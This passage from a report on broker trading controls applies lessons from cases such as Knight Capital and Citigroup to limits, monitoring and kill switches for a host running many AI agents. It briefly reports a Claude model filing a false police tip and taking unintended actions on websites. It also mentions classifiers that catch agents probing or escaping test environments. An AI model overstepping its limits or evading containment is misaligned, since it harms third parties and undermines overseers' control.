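Blocking an order can itself do damage if the order is half of a pair. In May 2018 a client of Citigroup's London broker wanted to move 3.5 million shares of a European company into its account there from another bank. The broker had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, so that the two orders cancelled out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got the first part, 2 million shares, into the closing auction. They found the rejected sale after the auction ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell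 back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, describes the incident in its *Final Notice* (2024) against the broker.

Article 15(6) lets a firm send a good order that a limit has blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances and for that specific trade. The risk management function must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it.

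### Merrill Lynch's limits were too high to matter

Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage business, had checks on an order's number of shares, value and price, and on possible duplicates. All were hard blocks, which refuse an order outright. According to *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary on the law blog SEC Actions, senior managers set many of the thresholds so high that the checks were ineffective. In July 2011, the limits on most orders from the business that served institutions were $250 million per order and at least 5 million shares, or in some cases 25 million.

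The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) cites a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Merrill Lynch's limit for it was 5 million shares per order, or roughly 63 days' trading. After the SEC began investigating, the firm cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

The SEC found that Merrill Lynch had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one case, on 17 May 2013, a trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum less than a minute before the close. Fearing that part of the order was stuck, the trader entered another for 150,000 shares and told an algorithm to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of trading, according to *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), an announcement from ICE, which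 owns the New York Stock Exchange. Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016) reports that the firm's limit would have allowed an order for 10 million shares. That was about three times the stock's normal daily volume.

A sensible limit on order size might not have prevented this, however. The first order was about 12% of the average daily volume and the second less than 5%, and many brokers would allow both. A price collar that cancelled any sale more than 10% below the last quoted price would have been more useful, because it would have stopped the firm from selling below about $81. The exchanges found that some of Merrill Lynch's trading desks had failed to introduce such a check by the July 2011 deadline.

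The Anadarko orders were for Merrill Lynch's own account. Two other incidents involved orders from institutional customers, but the broker made the mistakes. In September 2012 a Merrill Lynch trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer had asked the firm to spread it over the day. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys for a customer, and the price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds. None of the three incidents began with a fault in a customer's program, but they are still relevant to customers' algorithms because a limit of 5 million shares would have been no better at stopping faulty orders from those algorithms.

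Merrill Lynch could have learned from its own record that the limits were too loose. Between July 2011 and October 2014, it asked the exchanges more than 200 times to cancel trades as clearly erroneous. A Bank of America spokesman said most of the erroneous trades had been cancelled and the bank knew of no clients harmed. Merrill Lynch settled without admitting or denying the findings, paying $12.5 million to the SEC and $3 million to the exchanges.

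### Morgan Stanley raised the limit to fit the orders

Morgan Stanley's failure involved a customer's orders and a limit low enough to block them. The customer was Rochdale Securities, a small broker that sent its own clients' orders to the market through Morgan Stanley's electronic trading desk. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014), the desk put Rochdale in a standard "starter bucket" in 2009, with a daily limit of $200 million. Morgan Stanley's written procedures had no criteria for choosing a customer's first limit or for changing it later.

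On 25 October 2012, a Rochdale employee named David Miller turned a client's order for 1,625 Apple shares into purchases of 1,625,000, worth almost $1 billion. He hoped to share in the profit if the price rose after Apple announced its earnings that day, and if it fell, he could claim to have made a typing error. Rochdale bought about 860,200 of the shares, worth some $525 million, through Morgan Stanley.

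The orders would have exceeded the $200 million limit, so Morgan Stanley raised it to $500 million at 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at 3:23 p.m. Miller had not asked for the increases and didn't know he was near a limit. Morgan Stanley's account representative checked with him that the orders were not mistakes, then spoke briefly with a supervisor sitting nearby. One supervisor entered each change and another confirmed it. They selected "trading style" from a drop-down menu as the reason. One of the supervisors wrongly believed that the credit limits were mainly for catching typing errors.

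Morgan Stanley also had soft limits, which paused an order and alerted the account representative, who could release it. Miller's orders set off 20 of these alerts, 19 of them for exceeding $10 million. Staff released every order within seconds, and nobody considered the alerts when deciding on the second increase.

Morgan Stanley had followed its own procedure, which involved a request, two supervisors and a recorded reason. But the procedure did not require anyone to check whether Rochdale could pay for $750 million of shares, which is the purpose of a credit limit. Apple's price fell, and Rochdale lost about $5.3 million. That left it with too little capital to keep trading, and it closed within months. Morgan Stanley produced no record of ever refusing to raise a customer's limit for an order that exceeded it.

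If Morgan Stanley had kept to a $200 million limit, it would have blocked more than 60% of the purchases Miller made through it. This would not have stopped the fraud entirely, because a broker's limit covers only the orders that pass through that broker, and Miller bought the other 764,800 shares elsewhere. He went to prison for 30 months. Morgan Stanley neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings but paid a $4 million penalty, which the SEC (2014) announced in December.

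### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader was hedging the risk that this trade created for Citigroup, so the orders were the firm's own.

The order screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of index units. The trader typed the value, 58 million, in the units box and so created instructions to sell 58 million units at over $7,600 each. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) puts the total at $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader then checked a field that should have shown this total, but a data feed had failed and the software used a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which the trader expected.

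A pop-up listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks. The rest were soft, and the trader could override them all with one click, without reading them. One soft limit was set at $100 million for the whole basket of shares, but because of the missing data, its warning showed only that the total could not be found. The trader overrode the soft warnings, then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation box that showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion.

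| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entering the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to continue trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The orders went to an algorithm that divides a large order into small pieces and trades them over the day, which gave the firm some time to catch the mistake. The trader noticed it and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

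The automatic checks had stopped more than 90% of the basket by value, yet Citigroup still sold 24 times what the trader intended, mainly because the hard limits applied to each stock separately. The limit was $2 billion a stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without triggering it. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. By the day of the error, that limit was $4 billion, which was nearly 70 times the intended sale but would still have stopped the whole basket.

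Another control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had good reason to raise its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, but they had not reviewed it since. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup restored the 5% threshold, cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and gave London a $4 billion limit on baskets.

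The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018. The firm settled with both UK regulators and paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA.

### ESMA's guidance on hard and soft blocks

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls, following up the sudden fall in Nordic share prices that had accompanied Citigroup's error. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but that practices differed between firms and were "not always robust". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which draws on the review, doesn't say how many firms fell short or by how much, so its guidance is more useful than its findings.

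ESMA expects every firm covered by RTS 6 to have hard blocks, and strongly recommends soft blocks at lower levels as an early warning. It does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or a trading desk can override it. Anyone who wants to change a hard block should first review its parameters thoroughly with the risk management and compliance functions. Morgan Stanley called its credit limits "hard", but supervisors on the trading desk could raise them in minutes, so the limits would fail ESMA's test.

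ESMA recommends requiring traders to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order details. If the Citigroup trader had had to retype the size of the sale, he might have noticed the mistake. But retyping is slow, and if a firm required it for hundreds of warnings at once, its traders would soon look for ways around it.

The briefing also covers large orders that an algorithm divides into smaller ones. Firms should check the original order as well as each piece, and keep a running total of the pieces in case a fault makes the algorithm send too many. Traders should not be able to get a blocked order through by dividing it themselves.

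ESMA wants firms to choose their limits using quantitative data and to record their reasoning. Firms should test the controls before using them, after a major change and after any incident that suggests a control has failed. They should also count how often each limit is triggered. If a limit is never triggered, it may be too high, or the firm's orders may have been sound. At Merrill Lynch, the 200 requests to cancel trades would have shown that the limits were too high.

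Under the briefing, each firm chooses its own limits, so a European firm could still set one as useless as Merrill Lynch's. But it would have to explain the choice with figures, and a limit of 5 million shares would be hard to defend for a stock that trades 79,000 a day.

### Spending limits for the example host

Suppose a fault makes 1,000 of the example host's 10,000 agents each place a $50 order every second. Together they spend $50,000 a second, or $6 million in two minutes. If the host caps each agent at $500, every faulty agent stops after ten orders, and the total loss is $500,000. A cap of $100,000 across all agents stops the spending in two seconds.

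The host needs both caps. If the fault spread to all 10,000 agents, the individual caps would allow a loss of $5 million, while the overall cap would limit it to $100,000. Citigroup's limits on single stocks failed for the same reason, because they did not add up to a sensible overall limit. An overall cap alone would be unfair, since a few faulty agents could use it up and stop everyone else's.

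The period each cap covers matters as much as the amount. If the agents normally spend $20 a day each, they spend $200,000 a day together, and a daily cap of $100,000 would halt the whole service around the middle of every day. The same cap applied to each minute would hardly ever interfere, because average spending is about $139 a minute. Once that cap is reached, purchases should stay blocked until a member of the host's staff has looked into the cause, as with the European throttle. If the cap reset after a minute, the fault would cost another $100,000 each time.

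The host can base an individual cap on what it learned when vetting the customer. An agent that buys supplies for a dental practice and usually spends $120 a week does not need a cap of $5,000 a day. The host could start a new agent with a low cap and raise it after a few weeks of normal purchases.

The host's system should deduct each purchase from the cap before sending the order to the shop. Otherwise an agent could place several orders at once that each fit under the cap but together exceed it. The system should also add up related purchases, so an agent cannot get a $900 order past a $500 limit by splitting it in two.

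Checks on price and duplicates carry over easily to AI agents. The host could refuse an item that costs ten times what the customer last paid for it, or hold a second identical order placed within the hour. It could also catch mistakes like the Citigroup trader's by checking an order's total value. If an agent told to spend $60 on paper ordered 60 boxes instead, this check would stop the order, even though 60 is a plausible entry for either the dollar amount or the quantity.

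Soft warnings are less useful if the agent receives them. Software can dismiss 711 warnings faster than a trader can, and an agent trying to finish its task may treat a warning as one more step to complete. The host should send warnings to a person at the customer, and few enough that the person can read them. A message that opens with "This agent is about to spend $4,800; its usual order is $60" would be more useful than a long list of warnings.

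### Actions without a price

Limits are convenient to set in money because amounts can be added up and compared. Many agent actions have no such measure. One email containing a dental practice's patient list is worse than 500 appointment reminders, and a deleted file may be a spare copy or the only record of a year's accounts. The host has several partial substitutes for a monetary amount.

The simplest limit is on the number of actions. The host could limit an agent to 50 emails an hour, which would stop a flood of messages much as a message limit does at an exchange. For files, a proportion may work better than a fixed number, for the same reason that brokers compare an order with a stock's daily volume. Deleting 40 files is routine in a folder of 100,000 but alarming in a folder of 50. However, counting actions would not prevent a single harmful one.

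Lists of approved recipients work more like a broker's restricted-securities check, because a recipient is either on the list or not. The host could let an agent write freely to people the customer already corresponds with, and require approval before it writes to anyone new. The agent could still send the wrong document to an approved recipient. A list would also be inconvenient when an agent's job is to contact strangers, such as answering enquiries from the public.

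If an action can be undone, the host doesn't need to judge it so carefully beforehand. When an agent deletes a file, the host could move it to a folder that the agent cannot empty and keep it there for 30 days. The host could also save earlier versions of files that an agent changes. These measures take up storage, and they aren't suitable for information the customer must legally erase at once. They also don't work for email, because the host cannot undo a message that the recipient has read.

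A delay is the closest substitute for being able to undo an action such as sending an email. The host could hold emails to new recipients for ten minutes so the customer could review and cancel them. But a delay only helps if someone checks during that time. If an agent wrote an email at three in the morning, it would still go out unless the host required someone to approve it first.

| Action | Control that could replace a price limit | What it would miss |
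|---|---|---|
| Sending routine email | Maximum number an hour | One message with confidential contents |
| Writing to a new address | Customer's approval | A request the customer approves without reading |
| Deleting files | Recoverable copies and a limit on the share of a folder | Damage done before anyone notices the loss |
| Changing a shared file | Earlier versions | Decisions people make from the wrong version |
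| Publishing a web page | Delay before it appears | An error that nobody reviews in time |

The host will need to combine these controls according to how much harm an action could do and whether the action is reversible. This takes more judgement than a broker needs to set a credit limit, and it leaves more room for a host to choose controls that look thorough but seldom stop anything.

### Checking actions by formal proof

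*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a stricter way to enforce rules on agents. Its "Lean-Agent Protocol" lets an agent act only if a computer can prove that the action satisfies the rules. The protocol was designed with financial firms in mind and uses Lean 4, a programming language in which software can check mathematical proofs.

Rules are prepared in advance. Compliance staff write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital, and an AI model called Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, translates it into Lean. Lean's checker then compiles the translation, and Aristotle repairs any logical errors the checker finds.

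When an agent later proposes a trade, another program intercepts the request and extracts details such as the security and the number of shares. It combines these with current figures, including available capital, to form a statement that the trade complies with the rules. If Lean can verify a proof of the statement, the trade goes ahead. Otherwise, the system blocks the trade and records why.

Rashie reports no test of the complete system. The paper's figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, which Amazon's engineers had modelled in Lean. The figure suggests that simple checks could be fast enough for trading, but it doesn't measure how often Aristotle translates a rule correctly. Rashie plans to introduce the protocol by first measuring this while the system runs alongside human reviewers without blocking anything.

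Translation is the main weakness, as Rashie acknowledges. Lean can prove that an action satisfies the rule as written in Lean, but not that the written rule matches what the compliance staff meant. An attacker might also disguise a forbidden action so that the system treats it as a permitted one, and Lean would then approve it. Rashie suggests a fixed table linking everyday terms to the symbols in the rules, which would make such confusion less likely.

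The Market Access Rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and its requirement of exclusive control concerns who can adjust them, not whether they ever fail. Rashie therefore overstates the rule in arguing that a filter based on a language model cannot comply, even if it blocks 99.9% of forbidden trades, because it cannot guarantee compliance. There is still a good practical reason to want certainty. In the SEC's example of an order repeated 120,000 times, a filter that missed one order in a thousand would let through 120 orders worth $720,000. A filter that misjudged the order in the same way every time would let through all 120,000.

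The example host does not need a theorem prover to enforce a $500 spending cap, since ordinary software can reliably compare two numbers. Formal proof would be more useful where many rules interact, for instance when an agent may write to a supplier only about an open order and only with files from a particular folder. It cannot establish whether an email is tactful, or whether a document is confidential unless someone has already labelled it. It also would not have helped Merrill Lynch, because proving that an order was below 5 million shares would have let the same trades through.

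## Monitoring live activity and stopping it

Limits set in advance stop only the problems that someone anticipated. A customer's algorithm can lose money steadily on orders that each pass every check, or behave in a way that looks wrong only after hundreds of orders have gone out. So a broker also has to watch its customers' trading as it happens and be able to stop it.

### What the broker must watch, and how fast

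Paragraph (c)(2)(iv) of the American Market Access Rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires the broker to make sure that "appropriate surveillance personnel" receive immediate reports of executed trades. It does not specify what those people should look for or how soon they must act. The reports leave out orders that never trade, so they would not have included the false orders that Avalon's traders cancelled.

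Article 16 of RTS 6 is more demanding. While a firm is sending orders to trading venues, it must monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading, in real time for signs of disorder. Its systems must alert staff within five seconds of a relevant event, such as an algorithm triggering an exchange's circuit breaker (an automatic pause in trading). The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that doesn't report to that trader must both monitor it. An access provider must keep its monitoring, like its pre-trade controls, separate from the client's.

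| What the firm watches | Rule | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades | Market Access Rule, (c)(2)(iv) | Reports reach surveillance staff immediately |
| Disorderly trading | RTS 6, Article 16 | Alert within five seconds |
| The firm's exposure, and whether its records match the venues' | RTS 6, Article 17 | Continuously for exposure; in real time for records if the venue supplies them that way |
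| Market manipulation | RTS 6, Article 13 | Alert by the start of the next trading day, or by its end if the process is partly manual |

The five-second limit applies only to the alert. In a recital, the European Commission asked for a response as soon as possible, given "a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure". If an algorithm sent $6 million of orders a second, as in the SEC's example, $30 million would go out before the alert was due, and another $360 million would follow if a person took a minute to react. Such monitoring therefore cannot replace the pre-trade controls.

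Article 21 requires an access provider to have systems that automatically block or cancel orders that breach the provider's risk thresholds, come from people without authorisation, or are for securities the client may not trade. The provider must also be able to suspend or withdraw a client's access.

Monitoring staff still have to handle whatever the automatic blocks miss, so RTS 6 requires that regulators and trading venues be able to contact them at all times. The firm must also test its contact procedures periodically, including those for outside trading hours, and an access provider must know whom to notify when an error occurs.

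### The kill function

The kill function in Article 12 must be able to cancel selected orders as well as all of them, so a firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, in an emergency, it could only cancel everything or guess which orders to cancel. Compliance staff must be able to use the kill function themselves or reach someone who can, and the firm must have a written policy on when to use it.

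Large firms often run separate trading systems for different kinds of asset. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows them to use a mix of switches and procedures suited to those systems instead of a single button, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset, immediately. A firm could comply by having one manager give an instruction that five desks carry out at once, but not if each desk head had to agree separately.

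The kill function works only on orders that are still waiting to be filled. Suppose a customer's algorithm has tried to sell 1,000 shares by mistake and 600 have sold. Cancelling the order keeps the other 400 from being sold, but the sale of the 600 stands, and someone has to decide whether to buy them back. Cancelling orders also doesn't stop a faulty algorithm from sending more, so the broker needs to cut off the order flow as well, preferably first.

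Stopping trading can itself cause problems, as when Citigroup's London broker got only half of a matching pair of orders into a closing auction. Article 14 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. They must test these arrangements every year. They must also check that their controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

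### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because one of its programs failed to stop sending orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened.

The program was a router called SMARS, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

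In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing it on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

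| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts sending staff automated emails about SMARS with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| By 9:30 a.m. | The system has sent 97 of these emails, and nobody has acted on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up in an internal account |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading; they remove the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which sets off Power Peg on those too |
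| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight has stopped the orders |

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of its own, which led to more than 4 million executions, or about 1,500 a second, for 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion worth of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion worth of others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

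Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected it to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight also capped the prices of its orders, but the cap did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. All 212 orders were of this kind.

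Knight's monitoring was also weak. Its main risk screen showed positions but not their limits, so staff had to know the limits already. The screen produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out where the new ones came from. The early emails could have given Knight an hour and a half's warning, but they weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

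A kill function in the narrow sense would have done little for Knight, because its orders were trading so quickly and new ones kept arriving. Knight needed to disconnect its router, SMARS. It already had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered by their profits and losses, but nothing similar for SMARS. The SEC criticised Knight for giving technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

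In October 2013, the SEC announced a $12 million settlement, its first under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The fault was in the broker's own router, and its customers had done nothing wrong, so the case is good evidence about how to stop a malfunctioning program but not about how to supervise a customer. A customer's algorithm is easier to deal with in one respect, because the broker has no access to the code and can't be tempted to repair it while it is running.

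### Testing a fast stop on 400 AI agents

Knight's router followed fixed instructions, whereas agents built on large language models make a new decision each time, and many of them may react to the same event in the same way. In September 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena) tested whether simple automatic controls would still work on these agents.

They first measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved. Each model saw 108 market situations three times while holding 300 shares. When a situation included an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without any news, Luna never traded, but DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money.

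Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for a single share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought when the price was below $100 and sold when it was above. They ran the market 50 times for each combination of settings. Each run lasted an hour and included one of three shocks: a false headline, a moderate wave of selling by someone else, or a heavier wave that caused a crash like the one in May 2010.

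The study tested two controls that work without input from the model. The "fast path" freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. The hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The table gives the average of the largest price falls with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Moderate selling | Heavy selling |
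|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The fast path provided most of the benefit, and adding the hard limits made no visible difference to these averages. With both in place, the agents added at most 1.1 percentage points to any of the falls across 15 variations of the market and the agents. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks was much less useful. It never started in 300 runs with the false headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and lowered the average price that the pause uses as its reference.

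The fast path also halted trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it halted trading by the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and by the Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour and still gave most of the protection.

The agents in the simulation were simple, and the market was about as thin as a rarely traded stock's. The agents' shared interval also made crashes more likely. When each agent had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of the headline runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The controls applied to every agent in the market, whereas a real broker can restrain only its own customers. These results don't show how much that would help if other brokers did nothing.

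### Why a halted agent should keep its holdings

When an agent has lost too much, the broker could sell its shares or just stop it from trading. Many investors sell with a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. This is sensible for one investor in a large market, since the sale prevents further losses and barely affects the price.

In a market with hundreds of agents, Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with a stop-loss order that sold at the same 3% loss. The share price then fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of sales pushed the price down far enough to trigger the next. The fast path didn't help, because the stop-loss sales bypassed it. When the initial shock was heavy selling, the market collapsed in all 150 runs.

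A halt could leave people stuck with a falling share. Wang and Saxena tested this by making the share's true value drop by 8%. Agents without controls oversold it, and their investors ended up between 4.2 and 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the controls, the price settled within 0.1% of the new true value.

This only partly answers the objection. The simulation includes traders who reliably buy a share when it is cheap, so the price always returns to its true value and waiting pays off. In a real market the price might keep falling, and an investor who had borrowed to buy the shares might not be able to wait. The halt should therefore apply to the agent and leave the owner free to sell. If the agent's judgement is in doubt, someone else should decide what happens to its holdings.

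### What blocked orders cost

A broker also needs to know how much legitimate trading its controls prevent. Nandi, Bose and colleagues tested this in *TradeGauntlet* (November 2026). They built a simulated exchange and ran 1,680 short sessions on it, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models were given a legitimate task, either buying 40 lots cheaply or acting as a market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell. Some also received a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

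The test distinguished gates, which can refuse an order, from detectors, which examine the trading afterwards and raise alerts. Every conduct alert was for the same mistake, in which a market-making agent traded with itself because its new order matched one it already had waiting. Without gates, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, or 2 of 30 with the reminder, and Haiku did it in 3 of 240. The gates reduced the number to zero, which was bound to happen because they refuse any order that would match one of the agent's own.

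The gates also cut Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of this loss was unrelated to the mistake. Only 16 of the 89 orders the gates refused would have matched the agent's own orders, while 63 broke a separate rule against placing orders at more than two prices on the same side. The reminder caused no detectable loss of trading for Sonnet, but Haiku traded less after receiving it and made no fewer detectable mistakes.

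A broker should count refused orders as well as alerts. The gated agents were still trying to place the same orders, but a broker that looked only at alerts would conclude that they had stopped making mistakes. A customer whose agent has 16 orders refused in a morning may need a phone call even if no alert appears.

Nandi and colleagues trained a more sensitive detector that caught all 2,400 test sessions designed to get past the fixed rules, but it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions. A surveillance team that had to investigate all of these alerts might well start ignoring them. The figures come from a simulation with no real manipulation cases to check against, and the fixed rules are not legal definitions of misconduct. The study is more useful for its method of measuring alerts and lost trading together than for its exact percentages.

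### Whether a person could approve each action

Another way to prevent harm is to have a person approve everything an agent does. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a person "for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic", referring to agents that shop as well as those that trade (Breeden, 2026). She suggested that markets might need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

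When she took questions, she described human approval as unrealistic at the speed of agentic trading (Adoni, 2026, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*). The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has since called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, September 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

Breeden is right about an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second. With slower agents, the main problem is often their number rather than their speed. The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation decided once every four minutes, which is long enough for a person to read one order. But 400 of them make 100 decisions a minute, and no single supervisor could keep up.

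The example host has the same problem with its 10,000 agents. If each agent takes 20 actions a day and staff spend 30 seconds approving each action, the host needs more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. If customers approve their own agents' actions instead, each spends ten minutes a day. That is feasible, but many would soon click "approve" without reading, much as Morgan Stanley's staff released 20 warnings within seconds each.

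An order to sell shares may miss its price while the agent waits for approval, but an email to a new supplier can usually wait until morning. Approval is therefore practical for the few actions that can wait and could do serious harm, such as making a large payment or deleting a shared folder. The broker Robinhood already lets customers choose to approve each credit card purchase their agent makes, according to Adoni. For everything else, the host has to rely on limits, monitoring and the ability to stop an agent quickly.

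### When the example host should stop an agent

Some signs of trouble are clear enough that the host's software should stop the agent immediately and then tell someone. For example, the agent might reach its spending cap twice in an hour, send ten times its usual number of emails, or try to open the host's own settings.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a control of this kind. A classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, monitors Anthropic's Claude models for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks it before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

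Harm that looks like ordinary activity is much harder to catch. In July 2026 a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and disclosing the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month.

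European brokers have five seconds to raise an alert, but comparing the example host with them is a little unfair, because a broker's alert usually depends on something measurable, such as a breached limit, and the broker knows every exchange it is connected to. A false tip sent through a web form breaches no numerical limit. The host could narrow the gap by recording every outside site its agents write to and flagging the first time an agent submits a form to a police force, court or government office. It should also publish a contact address that someone monitors day and night, as Article 16 requires for trading venues. But it can't rely on complaints alone, since the Philadelphia tip was marked as spam.

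The host must also decide how much to stop. To be able to stop only some agents, it needs to label every action with the agent, customer and model version behind it, as Article 12 requires brokers to know the source of each order. Suppose 40 agents belonging to 38 customers start attaching the wrong files to emails one morning. If the labels show that all 40 run a model version released the night before, the host can stop that version and leave agents on other versions running.

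| What to stop | A sign that would justify it | Who decides | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | It repeatedly reaches a limit | The host's software | The customer, after seeing the reason |
| One customer's agents | A stranger appears to be using the account | Staff on duty | The host's staff, after speaking to the customer |
| One model version | Unrelated customers' agents develop the same fault | Staff on duty | The host's staff, a few agents at a time |
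| All agents | The host's own systems are faulty, or harm is spreading from an unknown cause | Staff on duty, or software if the overall spending cap is reached | A named senior manager, in stages |

Staff on duty need the authority to stop everything without asking a senior manager first. An unnecessary halt might make 10,000 customers lose an hour of work, but Knight's loss grew by millions of dollars for every minute its staff spent looking for the cause. The host can set a rule in advance that staff will stop all the agents if harm is still growing after two minutes and nobody knows why.

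Like the host's limits, the stop must work outside the agent, because an agent that receives a message to stop might finish its current reasoning first. The host should instead cut off the agent's access at the mail server, payment system and file store. These may be separate systems, but a single decision should cut off access to all of them, as ESMA requires of brokers.

### Half-finished work and restarting

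Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. It may have booked a flight but not the hotel, sent 200 of 500 invitations, or moved 600 of 1,000 files to a new folder. A broker that uses a kill function has a similar problem, but it can see the leftover position as a number of shares. The host needs a record of each completed step, or the customer will have to work out by hand what the agent did.

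The host can safely cancel anything that has not yet happened, such as emails waiting in a queue. But it shouldn't ask the stopped agent to repair what it has already done. If the agent misunderstood its task, it may misunderstand the repair too, and if many agents start reversing their purchases at once, the shops will face a second flood of requests. Knight's staff made matters worse with a hasty repair, and in the simulation the agents' automatic sales did more damage than the original shock.

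Steps that are dangerous to leave incomplete are exceptions. If an agent is halfway through saving a file, ordinary software should finish saving it or restore the previous version, as databases do. Some tasks also have deadlines. A company whose agent runs the payroll cannot wait until Monday for an investigation, so the host should ask such customers in advance who will do the work if the agent stops. Article 14 requires brokers to make similar plans for outstanding orders and positions.

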